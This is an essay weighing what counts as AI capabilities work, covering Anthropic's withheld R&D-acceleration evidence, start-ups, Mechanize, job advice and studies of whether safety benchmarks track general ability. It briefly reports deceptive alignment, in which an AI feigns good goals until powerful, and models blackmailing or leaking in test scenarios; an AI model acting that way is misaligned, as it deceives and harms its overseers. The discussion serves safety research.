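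Much of the evidence for the doubling came from models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October 2026. Adding newer unreleased models to the data raised the estimated acceleration on Anthropic's benchmark index from 1.7 to 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks someone who looked only at the public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. So anyone who judges the pace of capabilities work by what companies release will notice changes late.

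### The price of withholding the evidence

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR.

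Bensinger and Soares made much the same argument for not publishing, and on their view Anthropic was right to withhold the details if it was going to do the work at all. They would have less sympathy for publishing the headline result, "AI help can roughly double the pace of research", because every rival can learn from it that this can be done and that large spending on automated research may be worthwhile. The harm is probably small here, because the other leading companies already believed it.

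Outsiders lose more from this kind of secrecy than they did from MIRI's. Governments and the public have to decide how worried to be about a company's internal research, and some people want to regulate it, but the company chooses what they see. That matters because the evidence a company presents may not support its conclusions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk from automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR found that the survey of employees was too small and its questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before it could do all of it.

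The September figures show how much can depend on how a company classifies its own research. Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July went to safety. The company classed computing power as capabilities work if it helped safety and capabilities equally, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. A more generous rule would give a higher share for safety. Nobody outside the company could redo the calculation under either rule.

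### Judging a single private experiment

Suppose a student training small language models at home finds a change to the training method that makes them learn 20% faster.

A researcher with an unpublished experiment should start by listing who can see it. The list may include a supervisor, friends and anybody with access to the shared code. Conjecture warned its staff that an online document keeps its editing history, so deleting a paragraph does not remove it. If an AI assistant helped her write the program, the company that runs the assistant may have a copy, and her settings may let the company train on it. It's better to make this list before telling anyone else, since she can't undo sharing the experiment.

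The effect of an unpublished method depends more on what the people who know it could do with it than on how many of them there are. Four students sharing one graphics card cannot use it to bring AGI nearer. But a friend who works on training at a frontier company could try it within days, and if it works there, the student who shared it might as well have told the whole team. The same happens if the student takes such a job herself. However, most methods that help small models do little for large ones, so a single success at home is weak evidence that a company would want her method.

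A researcher with an unpublished result should also ask what people would learn just from hearing that she has it. Everyone already knows that faster training methods exist, and many people are looking for them, so they would learn very little from hearing "I have one that saves 20%". But if she had got a small model to do something that most researchers thought only a huge one could do, they would know where to look as soon as they heard about it, so she shouldn't hint at it on social media or in a job application.

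Last, she estimates how long the method would stay private if she said nothing. Many people and AI agents are already looking for faster ways to train GPT-2. If somebody is likely to find her method within a few months, her silence delays it by a few months at most. A more unusual idea might stay unknown for years, as chain-of-thought prompting did outside a small circle. Silence is then more useful but also harder to keep up. If she thinks the idea might help alignment, she can show it to one safety researcher she trusts before deciding, and add that person's name to the list.

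The advice to keep results unpublished is good for a student like this, but it is no use to an engineer at a frontier company, because the engineer's colleagues can all see the results.

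## Judging products, start-ups and jobs at AI companies

Most people whose work involves AI build software on a model that another company trained, or do ordinary jobs such as web design at the company that trained it. They have no research results to keep secret. Whether their work counts as capabilities work became a practical question in early 2023, when ChatGPT had just made it easy to start a business on somebody else's model.

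### A calorie-counting app

In March 2023 a LessWrong user asked whether someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone can ethically start a company whose app estimates the calories in a meal from a photograph. The user wrote that "AI company" used to mean a company that trained models to do new things, but that people now also used the term for companies that write instructions in English for a model they did not build. The user proposed calling a company that advances the state of the art an "AI capabilities company" and one that merely uses it an "AI product company". One commenter liked the distinction and said that people who want to build skills for alignment could reasonably work on products but not on capabilities.

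The calorie app is not capabilities work under the result test or the purpose test. It counts under the usefulness test, because a model that can count calories is more useful to someone on a diet. The effect test is harder to apply. The post's author thought more product companies would mean better AI, other things being equal, but could not decide whether this was a reason for any one founder to hold back.

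### A million dollars in model fees

The app's maker pays a model company each time a customer photographs a meal, and the model company can spend that money on training its next model. The post countered that language models might become a commodity, with so many suppliers that none makes a profit. Founders might also be able to run open or leaked models themselves, without paying the model companies.

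About half of this has happened. A founder can now download a model that is several months behind the best ones, and it can probably recognize a plate of pasta. But customers still pay a lot for the leading closed models. Anthropic said in May 2026 that its revenue was running at over $47 billion a year.

Suppose the app does well and pays Anthropic $1 million a year. If analysing a photograph costs one cent, that covers about 90,000 people who photograph three meals a day. The payment is about 0.002% of Anthropic's revenue. If Anthropic's progress were proportional to its revenue, a year of these payments would move the company forward by about 11 minutes. That is slightly less than the earlier estimate for a year's work by an average capabilities researcher.

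The true effect is smaller because this calculation leaves out several things. Part of the fee pays for the chips and electricity used to process the app's requests, so it doesn't fund research. If the founder gave up, many customers would use a rival app that also pays a model company. And 11 minutes of progress at one company brings AGI 11 minutes nearer only if that company is the first to build it.

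Revenue also attracts investors, who may put in several dollars for each dollar of sales. This increases the money the app brings to Anthropic, but not the app's share of the total, because other customers' payments attract investors too.

A more successful product can account for a much larger share of a model company's revenue. The Information estimated in 2025 that Anysphere, which makes the code editor Cursor, was taking in a little over $40 million a month. If half of that (an invented proportion) went to a single model company, that company would receive $240 million a year. That is about 0.5% of Anthropic's revenue in May 2026, but nearly 5% of its revenue in August 2025, when it reported a rate of just over $5 billion a year.

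Product companies can together pay for a good part of frontier research, even if losing any one of them would barely affect Anthropic. Ten thousand companies that each paid $1 million would provide $10 billion, about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue.

### Competition, investment and displaced founders

The post also raised the concern that a founder who pays OpenAI nothing may still push competitors into paying for its next model. Almost anyone can build a calorie app, so rivals will look for an advantage, such as a more powerful model. However, the post argued that leaving the market to a monopolist might be no better, because monopolies can be very good at investing in technology. It gave the example of Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly.

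Even a monopoly in calorie counting seems unlikely to fund anything like Bell Labs. A stronger reason to distinguish calorie apps from code editors is that competition between code editors rewards whichever model company is ahead, while competition between calorie apps mostly doesn't. Programmers quickly notice when a new model makes fewer mistakes, and a code editor that offers several models lets them switch the same day. No model can see how much butter went into the sauce, so calorie apps soon stop benefiting from better models.

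A start-up can also contribute to frontier training by attracting investment to AI. The money it raises for itself mostly pays its own staff, but a good product shows investors that AI can make money, and some of them will then invest in the companies that train frontier models. One calorie app is unlikely to change any investor's mind in 2026, though an early app in a new market might have done so in 2023.

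The last concern in the post was displacement. If you build the calorie app, the person who would have built it may build a fitness coach instead. The person who would have built the fitness coach then automates middle management, and the person who would have done that becomes a senior scientist at OpenAI. The post's answer was that such chains take years, and that the other founder more probably builds a calorie app anyway, loses to you after six months and goes back to ordinary programming. Its counterpoint was that people who lose their first choice of work are more likely to end up in capabilities than in alignment, particularly while capabilities work pays better.

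If each of the three moves in this story has an even chance, there is a one-in-eight chance that all three happen and OpenAI gains a scientist. The post left out the engineers the start-up hires, some of whom would otherwise have gone to a frontier company. For a start-up with ten engineers, drawing them away from frontier companies may well be the larger effect.

The post also gave reasons to found the company. A rich person who cares about alignment can do more than a poor one, though the world might end before the founder got rich and gave the money away. The founder might also gain influence as an important customer of the model companies. Against this, the post argued that money and power are addictive, and that people who cared deeply about AI safety had founded OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. That is a good reason to distrust a plan to start a frontier company for the sake of safety,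 but it seems a weaker reason to worry about someone who wants to sell a diet app.

### Scaffolding

Some product companies do more than pass a customer's question to a model. A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. Developers can write a program around it, called scaffolding, that gives it a goal, asks for the next step, carries out that step by searching the web or running code, adds the result to the text and asks again. Without retraining, a model with scaffolding can finish jobs that it could not finish in one answer. AutoGPT ran GPT-4 this way in the spring of 2023, and LangChain is a software library of ready-made parts for scaffolding.

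Scaffolding can count as capabilities work under the result test even when its author has never trained a model. AutoGPT was not much of a result in itself, since it often repeated steps without making progress. But today's coding agents work in a similar loop, and people use them for tasks that nobody could give to a model in 2022.

A commenter under *Request* suggested that ARC Evals' tests of GPT-4 inspired AutoGPT. The dates fit, since AutoGPT appeared about two weeks after the system card. But LangChain, the commenter's example of similar work, had been public for five months by then, so the tests seem to have made a difference of a few weeks at most. The commenter also thought the tests had done a lot of good, and ARC Evals could hardly have warned anyone about GPT-4's abilities without saying how it had tested them.

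There is also a case for building scaffolding early. If nobody had built any until 2026, the first good scaffold would have made every existing model more capable almost overnight, including models that companies had judged safe to release. Because people built it in 2023, they saw what it could do while models were still fairly weak. But frontier companies saw this too, and now train their models to work inside scaffolding.

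A founder can ask whether the scaffolding would help with almost any task or only the customer's. A program that lets a model read one hospital's appointment calendar is an ordinary product. A new way for a model to keep track of a week-long project would help nearly everyone who uses models, including AI researchers. If the founder publishes it, frontier companies can use it immediately.

### Mechanize and the market for training environments

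In April 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who all came from Epoch AI, announced Mechanize. The company is difficult to classify with the distinction from 2023. It sells reinforcement learning environments to the leading AI companies, but it trains no models and has no plans for consumer products in the foreseeable future.

An environment here is a simulated workplace. The AI company puts a model into it and gives the model a task, such as adding a feature to an application or finding a bug. A program grades the work, and the AI company uses the grades as rewards in training, which makes the model more likely to repeat what earned a good grade. Mechanize started with software engineering, and its long-term goal is to make it possible to automate all valuable work in the economy.

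By the end of 2025, such environments had become central to how frontier companies train their models, according to Barber and Denain in Epoch's newsletter. They cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* counts more than 35 companies that sell them. Some copy the screens of websites such as DoorDash so a model can practise ordering food. Each copy often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Deeptune, which simulates the work of accountants and customer support staff, raised $43 million in March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported.

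Mechanize doesn't train frontier models, but it isn't a product company in the 2023 sense either, because its customers buy its environments to make their next models more capable, whereas the calorie app's customers only want to know what is in their food. So it seems better to judge a product by what customers will do with it than by whether the seller trains models.

Mechanize sets no records, so the result test, read strictly, does not cover its work. The purpose test does, because the immediate aim of an environment is to make a frontier model better at a job. The effect test also covers it, unless the environments turn out not to work. Both tests also cover the work of staff who know nothing about neural networks. In its job advertisement *Junior Software Engineer*, Mechanize asks for someone who can program in Python and says that applicants need no experience of machine learning or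 AI.

AI companies seem to have valued the work. Two sources told TechCrunch that Mechanize was already working with Anthropic, according to a copy of the story in AI News' *Silicon Valley bets big on environments to train AI agents* (2025). Neither company would comment. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Google was negotiating to license some of Mechanize's technology and hire many of its best staff. Asianet Newsable's *Google Eyes $1.5B Investment In AI Coding Startup* adds that Google wanted these staff to help evaluate and develop its models. Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) reported in September that Google had completed the deal and that Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind since August.

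Google probably would not have considered paying more than $1.5 billion for Mechanize, a sixteen-month-old company, if it thought another seller could do the same work. But the price does not show how much closer Mechanize brought AGI.

### The reaction to Mechanize

Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, responded to the launch by calling Besiroglu a traitor. Another critic saw the news as almost confirming that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into work on frontier capabilities.

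The critics had two complaints, one about speeding up AI and one about trust. Epoch had received money from donors worried about AI risk, and some forum users thought its former staff were now using what they had learned against the donors' purpose. Barnett replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that he had never redirected money meant for slowing AI down. He said Mechanize was a new company with separate funding and did not plan to make meaningful use of benchmarks, data or tools from his earlier jobs. One critic found "meaningful" too vague to settle the matter.

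Another commenter imagined a lawyer who spends several years learning the trade at an environmental charity, then goes straight to a much better-paid job at a timber company. Many people would call that a betrayal, even if the charity had never asked for a promise. On the facts available, though, this commenter would probably have cleared Barnett of betrayal. Other people pointed out that the founders had been openly sceptical about AI risk for some time, and that anyone who took Epoch for a safety organization had perhaps missed this.

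The best version of the complaint about trust is that founding Mechanize makes it harder for the next forecasting group to do good work. A forecasting group does better work if it hires people who disagree about the danger of AI and lets them talk freely. If sceptics leave to found companies that speed up AI, worried colleagues will stop sharing information with sceptics, and donors will want to fund only people who agree with them. This would be a real harm even if Mechanize had no effect on when AGI arrives.

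### The founders' case

The founders do not accept that bringing advanced AI nearer is harmful. They expect full automation to cause explosive economic growth and much higher living standards. Besiroglu argued that wages could rise in jobs that complement AI, and that people whose wages fell would still have other income, such as rents, dividends and welfare payments. Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees with nearly all of this. But after listening to a long interview with two of the founders, he wrote in *You Better Mechanize* that their decision followed easily from their beliefs. They thought AGI was fairly far off and its problems would be easy to handle, and they did not mind some outcomes that he minds very much.

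In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) answered people who say their work will destroy the world. They complained that the AI safety community has no standard argument or single text to respond to. A commenter on the essay thought they were wrong to treat empirical evidence as the only kind that counts. The debate on alignment research involves the same disagreement about evidence, because nobody can yet observe the system that the critics fear.

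The founders also argue that someone will automate work whatever they do. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) write that people wrongly think they can choose between AI tools that help workers and agents that replace them. They argue that agents will be so useful that somebody is bound to build them, so the only choice is whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it. Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* rejects this determinism and argues that people can still influence which technologies come first, much as Bostrom proposed in 2002.

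But even if the founders are right that full automation is inevitable, this does not answer Soares. He also thinks humanity should build AGI eventually, and his request is about when, so the founders still need their claim that sooner is better. The inevitability argument also weakens their reason for starting the company. If others would soon have built the same environments, Mechanize does little harm, but it also does little to bring forward the abundance its founders promise.

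On the forum, some people thought Mechanize was less dangerous than the frontier companies. An investor in Mechanize was more worried about companies that want to build a "genius in a data center" than about AI that is useful for ordinary jobs. A critic replied that nobody can automate the whole economy without also helping to automate AI research. Mechanize's choice of software as its first market supports the critic's argument, because a large part of AI research is writing and debugging software.

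### Start-ups that want to help with safety

The launch also led to a wider discussion on LessWrong in April 2025. Someone building an organization to automate safety research asked what would make an AI start-up good for safety overall. People in the field had given them contradictory answers, and sometimes the same person had changed their mind within a month.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought almost all start-ups are good for the world and a very small number do harm, usually by betting on very powerful AGI or by speeding up research with AI. He worried that people in his own community are unusually likely to found the harmful ones, because they expect AGI sooner than other investors and founders do, and AGI is the obvious way to make money from that knowledge. He did not think Elicit, which helps researchers search the scientific literature, was making the world much worse,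 and he thought the image generator Midjourney and the song generator Suno were making it better.

The founder had also heard a much stricter view, that any AI start-up is bad because it draws investment into AI and so brings AGI nearer. Habryka granted that this might make even Midjourney harmful on balance, but he would not build a norm on it. Such a norm would be hard to justify, since the same argument applies to every satisfied customer of an AI product. Supporters of safety start-ups argue that these companies may attract money and talent that would otherwise have gone to companies that ignore alignment. They conclude that the total going into capabilities need not rise, though neither side offered figures.

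One commenter first said that every for-profit company founded by safety-conscious people had been harmful. After some discussion, the commenter limited this claim to general-purpose frontier companies and accepted that companies with a narrow, useful product and almost no chance of speeding up AGI were probably good. Someone else praised Haize Labs and Gray Swan AI, which look for ways to bypass models' safety rules so that developers can fix the weaknesses.

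A start-up that sells safety needs customers, and one participant asked who they would be, since the frontier companies have more money than any start-up and, in this participant's view, were not trying very hard to solve the problem. If the start-up can sell only what those companies will pay for, it may end up working on problems that embarrass them instead of the safety problems that worry its founder. The person who had started the discussion was by then moving towards a non-profit.

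Another participant suggested the founder could sell someone an option to buy the company for a billion dollars. The founder would then gain nothing from making the company worth more than that, and would have less reason to chase the most lucrative kinds of AI. A sceptic pointed out that OpenAI's cap on its investors' profits had not worked. The proposer thought OpenAI's cap was different because it gave people a reason to reach it.

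### Front-end work at a frontier company

Far more people face a choice between jobs than a choice between companies to found. A job hunter who could not find a position in safety asked about this under *Request*. The job hunter understood that a research scientist working on GPT-5 would be advancing capabilities, but was unsure about a series of milder cases:

- building the front end at OpenAI (the part of its software that users see)
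- building infrastructure at a strong company that isn't in the lead, such as Cohere
- working for a hedge fund that invests in AI
- joining a company that trains no models but brings OpenAI revenue
- working at Google on something other than AI.

One person answered that people should work on applications of existing AI, because the danger comes from advancing the frontier, and that nobody should do front-end or infrastructure work for a company that advances capabilities. By that standard, the job at a company that builds on OpenAI's models is acceptable, but the job at OpenAI is not, and neither is the one at Cohere if Cohere counts as advancing capabilities. The person did not discuss the hedge fund or Google.

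The amounts of money suggest a reason to allow a web designer to build a product that pays OpenAI but not to build OpenAI's own product. If a company with revenue of $47 billion a year had 5,000 employees (a round number for illustration), it would take in $9.4 million per employee, more than nine times what the successful calorie app pays in fees. But this average overstates how much revenue depends on one web designer, because a company that loses one hires another and loses very little revenue.

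Infrastructure work also has a more direct effect than front-end work if it means keeping the training computers running. An engineer who prevents a week of failures in a large training run brings the next model a week closer. People who want to avoid capabilities work therefore have a much stronger reason to turn down infrastructure work, although the forum answer treats the two jobs alike.

Another commenter on the request wanted alignment organizations to hire as many capable people as they could, to keep them out of capabilities research. Someone objected that this would reward people for threatening to go into capabilities and, based on conversations, expected that some would do so. The first commenter then suggested paying slightly less than the market rate. Job hunters who can't find a safety position might benefit more from another suggestion in the thread, to give more support to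 students and independent researchers.

### What 80,000 Hours advises

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) gives the fullest career advice on this question, and its recommendation is "it's complicated". It suggests, as a rule of thumb, that people avoid work if one of its main effects is to speed up progress towards transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as AGI would). But it allows exceptions, because some jobs may reduce risk more than they increase it.

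80,000 Hours thinks some jobs at frontier companies are among the best ways to reduce the risk. These include safety research, planning safe model releases, some governance work, and protecting model weights from theft. Access to a company's models, computing power and inside information can make this work more effective than it would be elsewhere. A responsible frontier company might also set an example. After Anthropic published a policy on when its models would need stronger safeguards, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar ones.

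But the vast majority of jobs at these companies mainly help the company succeed and so speed up progress. 80,000 Hours includes product, marketing, design, human resources, sales, operations and research on more powerful models in this group. It recommends avoiding all of these jobs unless the applicant trusts the company's leaders enough to feel very good about its influence on the world. It agrees with the forum answer about front-end work at most companies, but would make an exception for a company that deserved this trust. Among support jobs, it thinks securing powerful models is probably useful even at an irresponsible company, but handling that company's public relations is not.

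80,000 Hours last made large changes to this advice in August 2024, and one part is now out of date. That part says people generally expect work done after a model's main training, such as fine-tuning and building applications, to speed up progress less than making models bigger. OpenAI announced o1 the following month, and reinforcement learning at this later stage soon became one of the main ways to improve frontier models. Someone who followed the old advice might take a job building training environments and think it fairly harmless.

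People often defend taking a job at a frontier company by saying that someone else would take it if they didn't. 80,000 Hours finds this argument fairly weak, since a job offer is some evidence that the company expects you to do the work better than the next candidate. If the work is harmful, doing it better does more harm. High salaries and rapid hiring also suggest that these companies are short of good people.

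Critics think even this advice is too favourable to the companies. One forum user complained that the 80,000 Hours job board listed jobs in IT support, product management and software engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic. Nine months after a private letter about this, 80,000 Hours had removed one of the jobs the letter mentioned. Another forum user advises engineers not to join the companies at all, arguing that one more researcher would not much improve the odds, that no company has a workable plan for aligning AI that is smarter than people, and that a confidentiality agreement could stop an employee from taking a useful safety insight elsewhere.

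In reply to the complaint about the job board, someone argued that capabilities researchers would take the dangers of AI more seriously if they had lunch every day with a colleague who worried about those dangers. Worried employees can also keep records and blow the whistle, which outsiders cannot do. The critic said the crux was whether employees really did speak out. If they did, having safety researchers at these companies might do some good, but the critic had not seen enough of them do it.

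A newer 80,000 Hours page, *What should you do next?*, tells people at frontier companies that they have rare expertise and influence that may soon disappear. It reports that OpenAI employees objected to the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. It also names Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and founded a forecasting group. The last two examples show what people did after leaving, so they support taking such a job only for someone who is prepared to quit.

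Quitting can be difficult. Pay often rises the longer people stay, colleagues tend to share the company's view of the risks, and until 2024 OpenAI put financial pressure on departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize it. 80,000 Hours advises employees to keep savings and friends outside the company, and to notice if their job changes. It has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety roles to try out for other roles. Such an applicant should judge the new role from scratch, and could look at the alternatives 80,000 Hours lists, including government institutes, non-profits, universities and companies that build products without advancing the state of the art.

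## Measuring whether safety research also raised general capabilities

Someone who does only safety research can still speed up AI development if the methods that make a model safer also make it more capable in general. Safety researchers mostly argued about this from intuition, and Ngo doubted that anyone could cleanly separate safety research from capabilities research. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed measuring the effect instead.

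### Capabilities externalities

A researcher who tries to make a model better at noticing unusual inputs may succeed while leaving its other abilities about the same, or may also make it smarter overall. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the extra gain in general ability a capabilities externality. They don't consider it good or bad in itself, since a smarter model makes fewer mistakes but can also do more damage if its goals are bad or someone misuses it.

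Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to measure how much a method improves both the safety goal and a measure of general ability, such as accuracy at labelling photographs or scores on Atari games. They say a method should improve the ratio of safety to capabilities, and more cautious researchers should aim for almost no gain in capabilities. The comparison matters because more accurate image models also tend to be better at spotting unusual inputs. A new method for spotting them therefore has to do better than the model's accuracy alone would predict, and Hendrycks and Mazeika show that some methods do.

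In a forum discussion of this idea, a researcher who had done early work on human feedback objected to the ratio. One unit of safety progress with no capabilities progress has an infinite ratio, while ten units of safety progress with one of capabilities progress has a ratio of only ten, yet the researcher preferred the second. The researcher suggested multiplying the capabilities progress by an exchange rate and subtracting the result from the safety progress. The second project then scores higher if the rate is below nine. That seems a better formula, but each person still has to choose the rate, and Soares would presumably set it very high for research that doesn't help with the sequential part of alignment.

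### A checklist for authors

Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote a questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, for authors to fill in about their own papers. The first eight questions are about how the work would reduce existential risk and whether it would hold up in practice, for example if a company had to give up useful abilities to adopt it. The next six cover the balance between safety and capabilities, and authors can use the last question to add any doubts. They answer some questions in writing and others by ticking a box. One box is for work that helps with any of about twenty general goals, including efficiency, planning and "executing clear instructions". The sheet has no total score, and according to its instructions, no single answer settles the matter.

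Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, included a completed sheet. Their method looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens that pattern to change what the model does. These are some of their answers, shortened:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How does the work reduce existential risk? | It gives people ways to read and control what happens inside a model. |
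| Which dangers does it address directly? | Mainly deceptive alignment, in which an AI pretends to have good goals until it is powerful enough to pursue its real ones. |
| How does it improve safety more than capabilities? | The underlying model stays fixed and the method only nudges its behaviour, so general abilities don't improve in any broad way. |
| How could it hasten capabilities or existential risk? | People may worry less about deceptive alignment, and companies or countries may then race harder. |
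| Does general cognitive ability strongly predict the ability in question? | Box left empty |
| Does it advance safety by advancing other capabilities? | Box left empty |

The fourth answer is useful because it describes a harm that no benchmark would reveal. The third is harder to accept fully. Zou and colleagues also report a record on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions, with accuracy 18.1 percentage points above the model's ordinary result. Under the result test, that record is capabilities work. They would say that the model already knew the answers and only became more honest about them. That may well be right, but it means the sheet depends heavily on how researchers interpret their own results.

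Authors also have an obvious reason to leave boxes empty. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in a sheet for Jiminy Cricket, their set of text adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. To make the experiments affordable, they had modified a popular software library so that GPT-2 produced text faster. They admitted that this contributed to general capabilities research, but left the box that mentions efficiency empty because other tools already gave similar speedups. That is probably fair for one small change, but it is also the argument that someone else would have done it, and Conjecture warned safety researchers against relying on that argument.

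### Comparing safety benchmarks with general ability

Two years later, Hendrycks and Mazeika joined a larger group that checked the benchmarks themselves. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, were worried that companies and researchers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. If a safety benchmark mostly measures how capable a model is, anyone can raise the score by training a bigger model. Their method has three steps:

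1. They collected the scores of many language models on 12 general benchmarks, including school mathematics and exam questions. They used 26 chat models, which developers had tuned to follow instructions, and ran a separate analysis of 27 base models, which had not had this tuning. They rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread, so that none would dominate.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores along which the models differed most. That sum is a model's capabilities score. It captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models.
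3. They ranked the same models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, with every benchmark arranged so that higher meant safer. Then they calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

Two general benchmarks had a correlation of 0.68 with each other on average, so a safety benchmark that reaches this level is about as closely tied to general ability as an ordinary capabilities test. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.40 as low. These are some of the results for chat models:

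| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages; used in scalable oversight experiments | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
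| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The negative results at the bottom mean that the more capable models were more sycophantic and knew more that could help someone make a weapon. They also reflect well on the benchmarks, because a company can't improve these scores just by training a stronger model.

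How closely a safety measure tracks general capabilities can depend as much on its formula as on its subject. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, adds the squared calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model gets more accurate. Lower scores are better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time but always gives 80% confidence is less well calibrated, yet it gets a better score of 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10. Across the chat models, performance on the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure that leaves out the second term.

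Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied track general capabilities closely. They want every new safety benchmark to report its correlation with general capabilities, and they advise researchers to work on problems that will persist as models grow. Working on those problems makes sense even to someone who doesn't care whether the work is called safety or capabilities, because companies will keep training more capable models.

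The correlations don't support Ren and colleagues' broader conclusion that alignment theory is "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding safety research. They do show that plausible arguments were a poor guide to which benchmarks would correlate with capabilities. But alignment theorists mostly worry about a system that behaves well in tests but has different goals, and Ren and colleagues themselves say that current alignment benchmarks fail to capture such cases.

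### Later checks of the method

Studies from 2026 support part of this picture but give reasons to distrust the exact figures. The largest, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), ran 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. Scores on capability benchmarks for different subjects, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as scores on benchmarks for the same subject. This makes it more reasonable to sum up general ability in one score.

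Safety benchmarks on the same subject often correlated only weakly with each other, so there is little point in asking whether "bias research" as a whole tracks capabilities. For example, on BBQ, a set of questions about social groups, Ren and colleagues found a correlation with capabilities of −0.37 for questions where the text doesn't give the answer and 0.77 for questions where it does. They criticized Google DeepMind and other developers for reporting the second kind as a safety result. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlates more with reasoning than with other measures of bias, and that BBQ is often the only bias benchmark companies report for new commercial models.

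They also found that benchmarks with the same format sometimes agree more than benchmarks on the same subject. This could be a problem for the Safetywashing figures, because most of the 12 general benchmarks are multiple-choice, and so are QuALITY, ETHICS and the version of TruthfulQA in the table. Some of their high correlations may come from models' skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

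Small numbers of models are another weakness. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models on safety benchmarks for AI agents, including R-Judge, in which a model decides whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The ability to recognise harmless records had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge among the first nine models, but 0.16 among twenty. On a measure that averages success on harmless and unsafe records, the correlation was 0.71. Whether R-Judge looks like a test of capability therefore depends on the measure and the models.

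The same caution applies to Ren and colleagues' 26 models. If the models are treated as independent, a measured correlation of 0.40 could reflect a true correlation from about 0 to 0.7, and a measured 0.82 could reflect one from about 0.6 to 0.9. Many of the models share a developer, so the real uncertainty is larger. The results at the two ends of the table are therefore fairly reliable, but a benchmark near the cut-off could easily belong on the other side of it.

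Some newer evidence supports the negative correlations. Wang and colleagues found that models with more general knowledge did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, describes preliminary evidence from several of them that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own.

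### Human feedback and ChatGPT

All these studies compare finished models, so a researcher can use them to judge whether a benchmark is a good measure of safety, but not whether her new method will help someone build a stronger model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known case where this limitation matters.

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which was better. They used their choices to train simulated robots to do things that are hard to specify in a formula, such as a backflip. This looked like a step towards AI that does what people want even when they can't write it down. OpenAI later used the technique to train InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released in November 2022, in a similar way.

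Critics within the AI safety community say this work hastened ChatGPT, made Google compete harder and drew billions of dollars into the race for AGI. The researcher who had objected to the ratio replied that the excitement came from OpenAI's decision to give the public a free chatbot. Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant well before that and used it for research with almost no publicity. On this view, people should object to the publicity rather than the research. That distinction is useful to anyone who controls what happens to a method, but alignment researchers who publish a method usually don't have that control.

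Checking accuracy on general benchmarks probably would not have given a warning, because InstructGPT at first did slightly worse than GPT-3 on some standard language tests. The X-Risk Sheet does better, since its list of general goals includes following instructions and being helpful. Hendrycks and Mazeika also warned in 2022 that training on users' preferences can amount to making models generally smarter, because users prefer smarter models. The high correlation for MT-Bench fits this, but Ren and colleagues compared chat models with one another, so their results don't show how much human feedback added.

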